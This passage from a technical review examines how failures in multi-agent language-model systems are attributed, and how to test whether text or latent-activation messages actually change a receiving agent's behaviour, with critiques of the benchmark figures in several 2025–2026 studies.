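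| Method | 58 Magentic-One logs | 126 CaptainAgent logs |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 48.3% / 5.2% | 59.5% / 15.9% |
| Step-by-step | 34.3% / 6.9% | 28.3% / 17.8% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% / 20.7% | 63.7% / 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% / 29.3% | 68.8% / 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |

CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the log, was the previous best method for finding steps. EMFA correctly identifies only two more steps than CHIEF in the Magentic-One logs and five or six more in the others. But methods that organize the log seem far more accurate than simple prompting with GPT-4o. Over all 184 logs, EMFA's step accuracy works out to about 45%, close to the 43.5% of DeepSeek with ASCon's advice, although the two used different language models.

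Liao and colleagues used a published figure when it was higher than their own reproduction, so some of the other scores in this comparison come from the original papers. For example, AgenTracer's scores in the table average 64% for agents and 32% for steps, while Jiang and colleagues measured 50% and 27% on the same logs. Chen and colleagues left AgenTracer and three other methods out of their tests because they found no runnable code and could not reproduce the published results.

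EMFA may also fit this benchmark unusually well. It includes rules for recurring disputes over responsibility, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. Those rules could help it match the experts' conventions without making it better at finding causes. It also did worse with all three newer models Liao and colleagues tried than with GPT-4o, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular. Testing it on TraceElephant would show whether it can adapt to a different rule.

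### Repairing a step and running it again

EMFA asks a model whether a repair would have worked. A more direct test is to make the repair and run the rest of the task. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for single agents that work in several steps. For each step $s_i$, a language model proposes $K = 3$ small corrections, and the step gets the score

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \le K}\; \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the run succeeds with } s_i \text{ replaced by correction } k\big]$$

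where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One success in three is enough, and several steps can score 1. In the rope example, the planner's and the solver's steps could both do so.

CausalFlow reported repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across maths, programming, web search and medical research tasks. For programming, the reported passes and failures add up to more than the total, but correcting this would change the overall repair rate by only about two percentage points.

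The larger problem is that many of these repairs were not tested with a real rerun. According to the main text, only the programming tasks were rerun, and a language model predicted the result for the other three kinds of task. A manual check of some of these predictions found that 91% were right for search tasks and 86% for medical tasks.

The model that proposed the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the results fell by 21 percentage points on the web search tasks, where the repair rate had been only 21.9%. If both figures refer to the repair rate, almost none of those repairs would have happened without the answer. A correction that includes the right answer can fix a run at almost any step, so its success is weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure.

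Luck can have the same effect in a system whose models choose words at random. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if someone restarted it. Three restarts from the same step would then produce at least one success 49% of the time, so in a log with ten harmless steps, about five would score 1. Replaying each step unchanged, the control from the empty-notebook example, would reveal the problem.

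A method can also repair a failure without finding the mistake. On the programming tasks, having a model criticize and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, though with larger edits. On the medical tasks, this repaired only 4%, compared with 45% for CausalFlow. Local repairs seem more useful when rewriting everything would discard correct work.

DoVer applies the same idea to teams with an orchestrator. As Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, DoVer divides a failed run at the points where the orchestrator makes a new plan, proposes explanations based on the log, and tests them by intervening in the run. This avoids trying a correction at every step, but leaves untested any cause that DoVer did not propose. DoVer also requires software that can save and restore the system's state. The earlier problems with unrecorded state apply here too, and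 Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that irreversible actions limit such comparisons. For instance, if an agent has emailed the wrong bill to a customer, a replay cannot start from before the email unless the whole environment is a copy.

### Failures with more than one cause

Who&When and TraceElephant both assign exactly one decisive step to each failure. Suppose the planner writes 50 feet and the solver also forgets a $10 delivery charge, in a team without a checker. The right total is now $110. Correcting only the plan gives $100, and correcting only the delivery charge gives $40.48. Neither correction alone produces the right total, so if the other agents behave as before, the run has no decisive step under the Who&When rule.

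Zhang and colleagues' wording offers a solution, since they write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Correcting the plan would then also remove the solver's mistake, which makes the planner responsible. But the same reading can blame a harmless early slip that another agent had already fixed, because correcting the slip would also correct whatever really went wrong later. Liao and colleagues instead let the rest of the run unfold after the correction. This avoids blaming the harmless slip but doesn't explain the failure of the run with two errors.

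The experts who labelled Who&When often found mistakes by several agents. The formal rule is to choose the earliest decisive mistake, but according to the description of their work, they had to choose the most severe, and severity can be subjective. They discussed their differences until they agreed, so the final labels do not show which cases were disputed. A method that names the experts' second most common choice in a disputed case gets the same score as one that names an agent with no part in the failure.

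*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that preserves such disagreement by keeping several perspectives on the same failure. Researchers had mostly used this approach for subjective questions, such as what counts as hate speech. For the rope bill, the label could record that some annotators blamed the planner and others the checker. This seems better than forcing a consensus, although some annotators will disagree only because they misread a log.

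A run in Aegis-Bench can contain several faulty agents, each with its own type of failure. The benchmark has more than 9,000 runs, with automatically generated errors. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of ASCon on it and measured F1, a score that falls both when a method wrongly flags agents and when it misses faulty ones. ASCon scored 86.5% for identifying the faulty agents, about the same as a language model trained on the same data. When it also had to match each agent with the right type of failure, it scored 31.8%, compared with 17.9% for the language model. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's score for identifying faulty agents fell to 44.8%. Its score for identifying types of failure, regardless of which agent was at fault, fell from 38.3% to 7.4%.

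## Testing whether a text message changed its receiver's behaviour

In the $306 bill example, the solver applies the wrong discount rule after reading it in the planner's plan. But the solver can also read the notebook, so it might have applied the same rule whatever the plan contained.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals faced this problem before language-model teams existed. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the receiver acts differently because of the message.

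Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can learn to send informative messages without learning to respond to them. Two agents played a simple game in which each sent a symbol and then chose an action. The rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them. After training, each agent's symbol gave information about its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training, but gave each agent a random symbol instead of the one the other had sent. The table shows how much an agent's symbol reveals about its action, where 0 means nothing and 0.69 is the most possible with two actions.

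| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The symbols were just as informative when nobody could receive them. This happened because the network computed the action and the message from the same internal features. Those features already separated situations by the action the sender was about to take, so even an untrained message output varied with the action. With normally trained agents, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The receiver had little to gain from using the message, since it could predict the sender's action about as well from the rewards alone.

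A receiver can also use messages without its actions correlating with them. For example, one agent might always announce its action truthfully, and the other might always choose the best reply. Because the rewards vary randomly between games, the best reply to the same announcement is sometimes the first action and sometimes the second. Over many games, the receiver's actions appear unrelated to the messages, even though it uses the message every time. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while holding the situation fixed.

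### Measuring influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this. Let $p(a \mid m, s)$ be the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ after message $m$ in situation $s$. The influence of $m$ is

$$I(m) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a \mid m, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde m} p(\tilde m \mid s)\,p(a \mid \tilde m, s)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

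The sum is the receiver's average behaviour over the messages $\tilde m$ that the sender could have sent, weighted by how likely each one was. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the receiver's behaviour after the actual message matches this average, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. The situation $s$ has to include the receiver's memory, since otherwise an earlier event could affect both the message and the action.

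Suppose the receiver chooses A with probability 0.9 after the actual message, and with probability 0.5 on average over the alternatives. Then

$$I(m) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

A message that lowered the probability of A to 0.1 would also score 0.368. The measure gives the size of a change in behaviour but doesn't show whether the change helped. C3 and other methods of assigning credit for rewards address that question.

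The score also depends heavily on what else the sender might have written. Suppose the sender has two possible messages, which lead the receiver to choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If they are equally likely, the first has an influence of 0.368. If the sender writes the first 99% of the time, the average probability of A is 0.892 and the first message's influence falls to 0.0003, even though the receiver responds to each message as before. A planner that always copies the same wrong rule from the notebook would have no influence by this measure. An investigator who wants to know whether the solver follows the plan should therefore write some alternative plans and give them equal weight.

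A message's influence can be brief, so an average over a whole run can make an important message look trivial. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in two games, with an extra reward for influencing others through messages. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

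In an earlier experiment without a message channel, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent could tell from this movement that there was an apple outside its own field of view. Tests that replace only the messages in a log would miss a channel like this one.

A language model agent could write too many different messages to average over them all, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few. They also warn against removing the message, which has the same drawback as silencing an agent in a team.

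### Changing the text and the speaker separately

A language model receives a message as text with a label that identifies its author, and either part could affect what the model does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested the text and the label separately. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing A or B each time. In some games, each agent first sent the other a one-sentence message that was not binding and did not directly affect the payoffs. Agents switched between A and B from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

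That comparison doesn't show that the agents' choices were affected by the messages they received. An agent that writes "I will choose A" may then choose A because it wrote that sentence, and the messages also change the history that both agents read in later rounds. In their first follow-up experiment, Lorè and colleagues therefore took 38,400 recorded decisions, kept the history fixed, and recomputed the probability of A with different versions of the current message.

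If $p_t$ is the probability of A in round $t$, the expected rate of switching between two rounds is

$$E_t = \underbrace{(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

An agent can switch because its preference moved from one round to the next (drift), or because it was undecided in both (uncertainty). If it chooses an option with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.5 in the next, its expected switching rate is 50%, of which drift contributes 16 percentage points and uncertainty 34. The table gives the reduction in this rate, in percentage points, compared with no message.

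| Text in the prompt | Labelled as written by | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | Partner | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message | Partner | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message | Agent itself | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | Agent itself | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text | Nobody | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
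| Unrelated text | Partner | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Both the text of a message and the label naming its author affected how often Qwen switched. The partner's message reduced switching by 21 points more than unrelated text with the same label. The same message had a third of the effect when the label named the agent itself as the author. Unrelated text without a label also reduced switching, mostly by making Qwen more decisive within each round.

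Qwen responded as strongly to its own words labelled as the partner's as it did to the partner's actual words. The messages therefore affected its behaviour, but the effect did not require content that only the partner could have supplied. Both players ran on the same model and probably wrote similar sentences, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen used information from its partner or just reacted to a typical sentence.

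Granite's results show why the replay was necessary. Messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but its partner's latest message had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from earlier messages, the agent's own messages or the accumulated history.

A second experiment found that Granite and Gemma do respond to their partners, despite the small effects in the table. The table can miss a response because it measures switching. For example, if a message raised the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.9 in every round, the expected switching rate would be 18% both before and after. The second experiment combined the partner's last action, A or B, with a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. In Granite, the self-interested message raised expected switching by 19.9 points relative to the other message when the partner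 had just played A, and lowered it by 12.7 points when the partner had played B. The equally weighted average of these two effects is 3.6 points, which would hide most of the response.

The models are small and choose between two letters, and the fixed histories don't show how a changed choice would affect later rounds. In a third experiment, Lorè and colleagues edited the models' activations and let the games continue.

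### Corrections and new errors

Messages can change many answers without changing a team's accuracy. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer each question independently and saved the answers. One agent then received a message from another and could revise its answer. As a control, the same agent could revise its saved answer without a message, which separates the effect of the message from the effect of a second attempt.

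They measured how often a wrong receiver became correct after hearing from a correct sender, and how often a correct receiver stayed correct after hearing from a wrong one. A receiver that always copied the sender's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions (MedQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K):

| What the receiver gets | MedQA, errors corrected | MedQA, correct answers kept | GSM8K, errors corrected | GSM8K, correct answers kept |
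|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% | 13.0% | 92.4% |
| The sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 39.1% | 70.7% |
| The sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

On GSM8K, sending the full reasoning raised the share of errors corrected by 38 percentage points compared with a second attempt alone, but it also raised the share of correct answers spoiled by 40 points. Estimated accuracy over the whole benchmark went from 94.74% to 94.68%, so someone who compared only those two figures would conclude that the messages had no effect. The overall figures are also close because the agents disagree on few of the benchmark's questions.

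The reasoning made senders more persuasive whether or not they were right. On MedQA, receivers still showed some judgement, since they adopted a correct answer more often than they abandoned one after a wrong sender's message. When Li and colleagues instructed receivers to verify messages in a structured way, the receivers kept more correct answers but accepted fewer corrections. The effect of a message therefore depends partly on the receiver's prompt, and an effect measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

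### Agreement after a discussion

When agents disagree at first and then all give the same answer, they may have pooled what they knew or only copied one another, and we can't tell which from the final votes alone. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they answer independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is $0.7^3 / (0.7^3 + 0.3^3)$, or 93%. If the second and third agents simply adopt the first one's answer, the chance is still 70%.

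Agents that share a model or a notebook can agree without exchanging messages. If they agree on 80% of questions when they cannot communicate and on 85% after a discussion, the discussion accounts for at most a small part of the agreement.

According to Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Huang and colleagues' CAGE-CAL method compares agents' answers after communication with those from a matched run without it. The comparison showed that communication can produce a correlated consensus. A system that uses the share of votes as its confidence would wrongly count this consensus as evidence. Zhang and Emu adapt the measures of signalling and listening for use with latent messages.

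The matched run shows how much agreement the discussion added, but not whether the agents exchanged anything beyond their answers. Changing a fact that only one agent knows would test that. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest caution about what discussion usually achieves, because the receiver rarely reached the right answer when both agents started with wrong ones, so most of the corrections came from an agent that already had the answer.

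### Scoring the links in a team

With more than two agents, the effect of a message depends on who can receive it and pass it on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this by controlling what one agent wrote. For agent $i$, they record whether the forced output changes the correctness of the team's final answer:

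$$\text{CAPE}_i = \mathbb{1}\big[\,y(\mathrm{do}(O_i = \hat O_i)) \ne y_{\text{original}}\,\big], \qquad \text{TCTE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{CAPE}_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

Here $O_i$ is the agent's output, $\hat O_i$ is the forced output, $y$ is 1 if the team is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $d_i$ is the number of links the agent has. The second score summarizes a whole topology of $N$ agents.

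Shen and colleagues had a team of six GPT-3.5 agents answer multiple-choice questions. They then prompted one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions the team had got right, and gave one agent the correct answer on 500 the team had got wrong. They tested topologies ranging from a chain to a fully connected team. Planted errors spread most in the fully connected team, and the topology score was up to 19% lower in the chain. Correct answers also spread better with more links, raising the score by 10.5%. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of links.

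The topology score gives less weight to agents with many links, so it is not a rate of changed answers. If $d_i$ counts links in both directions, a fully connected team of six can score at most 0.45, while a chain can reach 0.80. Even so, the dense team scored higher, so the difference in how often answers changed was probably larger than 19%. CAPE's definition also counts the answers that would have changed by chance in a rerun without any planted answer.

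A forced output goes to all of an agent's neighbours at once, so this method cannot identify which link mattered. E2-Explainer, described by Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, removes one link at a time. It blocks the message from one agent to another, keeps all the agents, prompts and other links, and reruns the team. The link gets credit for any fall in the task score and for any rise in entropy, which measures how inconsistent the team's answers are over five runs. If all five runs give the same answer before the removal and split three to two afterwards, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.67.

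The method then keeps the highest-scoring links, up to a chosen number, and adjusts the selection so that the team can still run. Testing every link takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues train a smaller model on the results to choose the links for new teams. When they instead removed links at random from automatically designed teams, accuracy usually fell, but a few random selections preserved or improved it.

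The consistency score could give harmful links a high score. Suppose one agent persuades the whole team of a wrong answer, so that all five runs agree on it. Blocking that agent's message makes the others disagree again, which raises the entropy and therefore the link's consistency score. The task score cannot correct this if the team still fails with the message blocked. E2-Explainer also sets negative effects to zero, so its scores don't distinguish a harmful link from one with no effect.

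### Messages that repeat each other

Removing links one at a time has the same weakness as removing one of two identical checkers. If the solver can learn the right discount rule from either the plan or the notebook, the links to both score zero. A developer who deleted every link that scored zero would delete both.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced communication faults, such as undelivered messages, into teams with sequential, hierarchical and flat topologies. About 95% of runs failed in the sequential and hierarchical teams, compared with 32.1% in the flat team, which had an additional path for information. A test that blocked one message in the flat team would often find no effect, even if the receiver relied on the information in that message.

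One remedy is to block links in pairs, but a team of five workers who can all message each other has 20 one-way links and 190 pairs. Finding the links that carry the same fact and blocking them together takes fewer runs. The investigator can use the log to choose which links to group, as long as they then test the group by rerunning the team with those links blocked.

A message can also have no effect because its content was lost on the way. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracks planted pieces of information through teams of agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, 96 to 100% survived in topologies with direct links. In a branching tree 78% survived, and in a topology where several paths converge 50% did, because agents in both had to pass the information on. If changing the original sender's message doesn't change a receiver's behaviour, the investigator should check whether the change reached the receiver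 before concluding that the receiver ignored it.

Extra paths also offer little protection against an error at their common source. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the extra path improved results by less than 0.7% when the fault occurred before that path received the information it needed.

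## Testing channels that carry activations instead of text

If the planner in the notebook system sends the solver a text plan, an investigator can find the line about the discount, rewrite it and run the system again. Some newer systems send activations instead. The investigator can't read these in a log to check whether the message mentioned a discount, and there is no line to rewrite. The investigator can still swap the whole message for another and see how the receiver's answer changes.

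### How agents send activations

Several of these systems send a key-value cache. As a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. To process a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to calculate each earlier token's weight, then adds up the values using those weights. Caching the keys and values avoids recomputing them. An agent can also send its cache to another agent running on the same model. The second agent can then continue as if it had processed the text itself.

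Other systems send activations from the model's last layer, or they send embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input. In CIPHER, which Zhang and Emu describe, the sender averages the embeddings of all the candidate words at each step, weighted by their probabilities, and sends that average instead of a single word.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, give three reasons to avoid text. Turning activations into words loses information, words are ambiguous, and a model has to write them one token at a time. In one test with two small models, answering a question took 1,596 milliseconds when one model first wrote an analysis for the other, including 1,312 milliseconds to write the analysis. With a cache instead of text, answering took 445 milliseconds.

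C2C connects two different models. A small trained network converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds it to the receiver's cache. A switch at each layer can turn this addition off.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which needs no training but requires agents with compatible caches, normally copies of one model. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text. Each of the first three reads its prompt and then takes up to 80 steps in which it feeds its last-layer activations back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Zou and colleagues call these activations "latent thoughts". The agent then passes its cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own.

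Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS is about four times faster than the same team using text and, in the sequential version, 2.8% more accurate. When they replaced the latent channel with text, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%, but they sent only the last 128 tokens of each text. A team that reasoned and communicated in full text scored 92.3%, so truncating the messages may explain most of the drop.

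The caches also accumulate because each agent forwards the cache it received along with its own, as *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes. The solver's incoming message therefore contains material from every earlier agent, and replacing it tests all of them at once.

To make the process readable, LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context but still passes only the latent message to the next agent. On 100 maths problems, the debug text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. This agreement doesn't show that the text describes the latent message, because agents tend to get easy problems right in both the text and the final answer, whatever they send each other.

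*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) shows that readable text can also look fine when someone has altered the cache sent with it. Authentication can detect changes made in transit, but not a dishonest sender.

### Four messages for the same question

A team may score higher with a latent channel even if the receiver uses nothing the sender worked out, because receiving any cache might change how it answers. To separate this effect from use of the sender's work, Zhang and Emu give the receiver four different messages for the same question and keep its prompt, weights and settings fixed.

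The test compares four settings. In the first, the receiver gets no message. In the second, it gets the current-example message, which the sender produced from the current question. In the third, it gets the other-example message, which has about the same length but which the same sender produced from a different question in the same test set. In the fourth, the receiver can produce a message itself from the current question, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation.

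| Comparison of accuracy | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Current-example minus none | Total effect of the channel |
| Other-example minus none | Effect of receiving any normal message |
| Current-example minus other-example | Effect of content specific to this question |
| Current-example minus self-generated | Benefit of having a separate sender |

If $U$ is accuracy in each setting, the total effect splits into two parts:

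$$\underbrace{U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}}_{\text{any message}} \;+\; \underbrace{U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}}_{\text{specific content}}$$

This is always true because $U_{\text{other}}$ cancels out. It doesn't assume that the two parts come from separate mechanisms inside the receiver.

Zhang and Emu applied the method to LatentMAS with 40 latent steps. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the result in percentage points was

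$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

Receiving a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by about six points, and receiving the right message recovered most of that loss. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a test that only switched the channel on and off would show almost no effect.

On the harder problems of MATH500, the same model gained 15 points:

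$$15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67$$

More than half of this gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The interval for the contribution of the message's specific content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so that contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the gain.

With Qwen3-8B, the GSM8K result was 1.67 = 3.96 − 2.29, which reverses the signs of both parts. On MATH500, the larger model gained 10 points. Of these, 8.13 remained when the message came from a different problem, and the interval for the effect of the message's specific content includes zero.

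The receiver could sometimes do without a separate sender. On GSM8K with the 4B model, it scored 2 points higher with a message it generated itself than with the sender's, although the interval includes zero. On MATH500 with the 8B model, it scored 10 points higher with the sender's message, with an interval from 2.5 to 20. Zhang and Emu take this as evidence that a separate agent can add value. I find the MATH500 result hard to interpret, because the figures also imply that the self-generated message was no better than none, while the sender's message about a different problem helped by 8 points. A message about the wrong problem is unlikely to contain much useful reasoning, so the benefit may come from the sender's prompt or format.

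It may also be due to chance. The MATH500 tests used 60 problems for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model, with one random seed each, so a 10-point difference for the larger model is four problems. The GSM8K tests used 100 problems and three seeds for the 4B model, and 60 problems and two seeds for the 8B model.

Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the receiver's first word, but this measure predicted accuracy poorly. Some messages changed these probabilities a lot without raising accuracy on GSM8K, and others raised accuracy on MATH500 while barely changing them.

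### Facts that only the sender knows

If a message's specific content has no effect on GSM8K performance, the channel may be unable to carry useful content, or the receiver may not need any because it can solve the problem alone. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) distinguishes these explanations with a task the receiver can't solve alone. The sender reads four made-up facts, each linking a random seven-letter name to a random seven-letter word. The receiver sees only a question asking which of the four names goes with a given word. The facts are new in every example, so the receiver can't have learned them in training.

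They tested LatentMAS, C2C and KVComm, which sends the cache for only some of the model's layers. Alongside the normal message and one from another example, they tried a message from a sender that had read irrelevant facts, and a cache filled with zeros. As a check, they also gave the receiver the facts as text. These are the average results with Qwen3-8B as the receiver, over three runs of 500 questions:

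| System | Right message | Another example's | Irrelevant facts | Zeros | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% | 100.0% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 99.8% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS clearly transmits the facts. When its receiver was given another example's message, it picked the answer that fitted that example's facts about 65% of the time, compared with 22% when the message contained irrelevant facts. LatentMAS also got every question right when the facts were in short prose paragraphs. It scored at least 99% with three of four other models and about 85% with the fourth, Mistral-Nemo-12B.

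KVComm transmitted a little, even though Cheng and colleagues chose its layers using examples of the same task. C2C transmitted nothing detectable, and the same was true with prose. That result may be more informative about the task than about C2C's benchmark gains, because both models read the same input during C2C's training, whereas this task requires passing on facts that the receiver has never seen. The pair of models also appears in C2C's published results only as a single point on a graph.

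### Where the audits agree

Cheng and colleagues then tested LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, with 500 questions and five runs per setting. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so they set a margin of 2.8 points in advance, based on the gain that Zou and colleagues claim over text, and tested whether the effect of the specific content was smaller than that. The effect was smaller than the margin in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark.

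This margin is generous, since in Zou and colleagues' tables the sequential version gains an average of only about 1.5 points over text across the Qwen3 models. Four of the seven combinations would still have passed with a margin of 1.5 points. The largest gains in those tables, up to 5.4 points, are on programming, which Cheng and colleagues left out because the benchmarks have fewer than 500 problems.

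They also ran the receiver without any message on five combinations, so their total effect can be split in the same way. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. Figures are in percentage points and list the total effect first, then the effect of receiving any message, then the effect of its specific content.

| Benchmark and model | Zhang and Emu | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
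| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 | −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 1.67 = 3.96 − 2.29 | 0.64 = 0.64 + 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 = −2.97 + 2.34 | −7.36 = −7.56 + 0.20 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 = −1.56 + 1.56 | −0.04 = 0.32 − 0.36 |
| MedQA, 8B | not tested | 11.00 = 10.60 + 0.40 |

The audits agree best on GSM8K with the 4B model, where any message lowers accuracy and the right content recovers part of the loss. But the effect of specific content is smaller in the larger audit in every row they share. The reversal that Zhang and Emu found with the 8B model was probably due to chance, since Cheng and colleagues found no effect there with about 20 times as many answers.

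However, the two audits used different questions. Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions from the training sets, which the models may have memorized, in which case the receiver would need less help. They repeated the 8B test on GSM8K's official test questions and found an effect of −0.64, but the sign varied between runs. Neither result covers MATH500, where the receiver fails alone more often and the content may help more.

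Nearly all of the 11-point gain on MedQA remained when the receiver got another question's message, so most of the gain is not evidence of successful communication. Much of it may come from formatting. The receiver failed to give a readable answer 554 times out of 2,500 without a message and 34 times with the right message, and Cheng and colleagues counted these failures as wrong answers. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right more often without a message (82%) than with one (76%), although without a message it may have given readable answers mainly to the easier questions.

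### Messages between diffusion models

The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* run on diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and revise it over several passes. Each latent message is four lists of 128 numbers. A small network, trained separately for each task, writes and reads these messages while the language models stay unchanged.

The study used three tasks that split the necessary information between agents. The first requires following a chain of facts. In the second, one agent knows which of ten slots it needs and another has the table of codes. The third, QASC, consists of science questions that each depend on two facts, and each agent gets one fact.

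| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's | Total = any message + content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 64.3 = 0.7 + 63.6 |
| Slots and codes | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 90.2 = −9.8 + 100.0 |
| QASC | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0 |

In the chain task, changing one of the sender's facts changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of cases, and 72.9% of the answers matched the new fact. These large effects are consistent with the small ones on GSM8K, because here the receiver lacks a fact it needs.

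On QASC, the effect of content is four times the channel's actual benefit, because a wrong message did much more harm than no message. The researchers always took each wrong message from a question with a different answer letter, and they had trained the messages to preserve the answer letter. The receiver may therefore have been following the sender's guess at the answer instead of combining the two facts.

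The timing of the exchange also mattered. On QASC, one exchange just before the final answer gave 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges spread over the process. With slots and codes, one late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the agent with the table has to learn the slot before it can look up the code. An investigator who tested only a late exchange would wrongly conclude that the channel was useless.

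### Choosing a replacement message

The apparent value of a message depends heavily on what replaces it. In the MedQA test, Cheng and colleagues tried four alternatives to the right cache:

| Replacement | Accuracy | Apparent value of the right message |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.0% | 75.2 points |
| Zeros | 60.5% | 14.7 points |
| No message | 64.2% | 11.0 points |
| Another question's message | 74.8% | 0.4 points |

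The random numbers had the same average and spread as the real cache at each layer, yet they stopped the receiver from answering. This shows that the receiver is sensitive to the channel, but not whether it uses the content. Sending zeros also differs from sending no message, because the receiver still gives weight to the empty positions, which leaves less for its own prompt. With zeros, accuracy on MedQA was 3.7 points lower than with no message.

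A message taken from another example avoids these problems because it is a real message. Cheng and colleagues swapped caches within a fixed set of questions, so both settings used the same caches and only their pairing with the questions changed. But a swapped message is not a neutral baseline. In the test with made-up facts, it lowered LatentMAS's accuracy to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the receiver followed the wrong facts. A message from a sender with irrelevant facts gave 24% accuracy, so it is the better baseline for measuring how much the right facts help.

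The replacement can also contain the right answer by chance. The two questions had the same answer in 1.4% of the GSM8K pairs, but in 26% of the ARC-Challenge pairs, where each question has few answer options.

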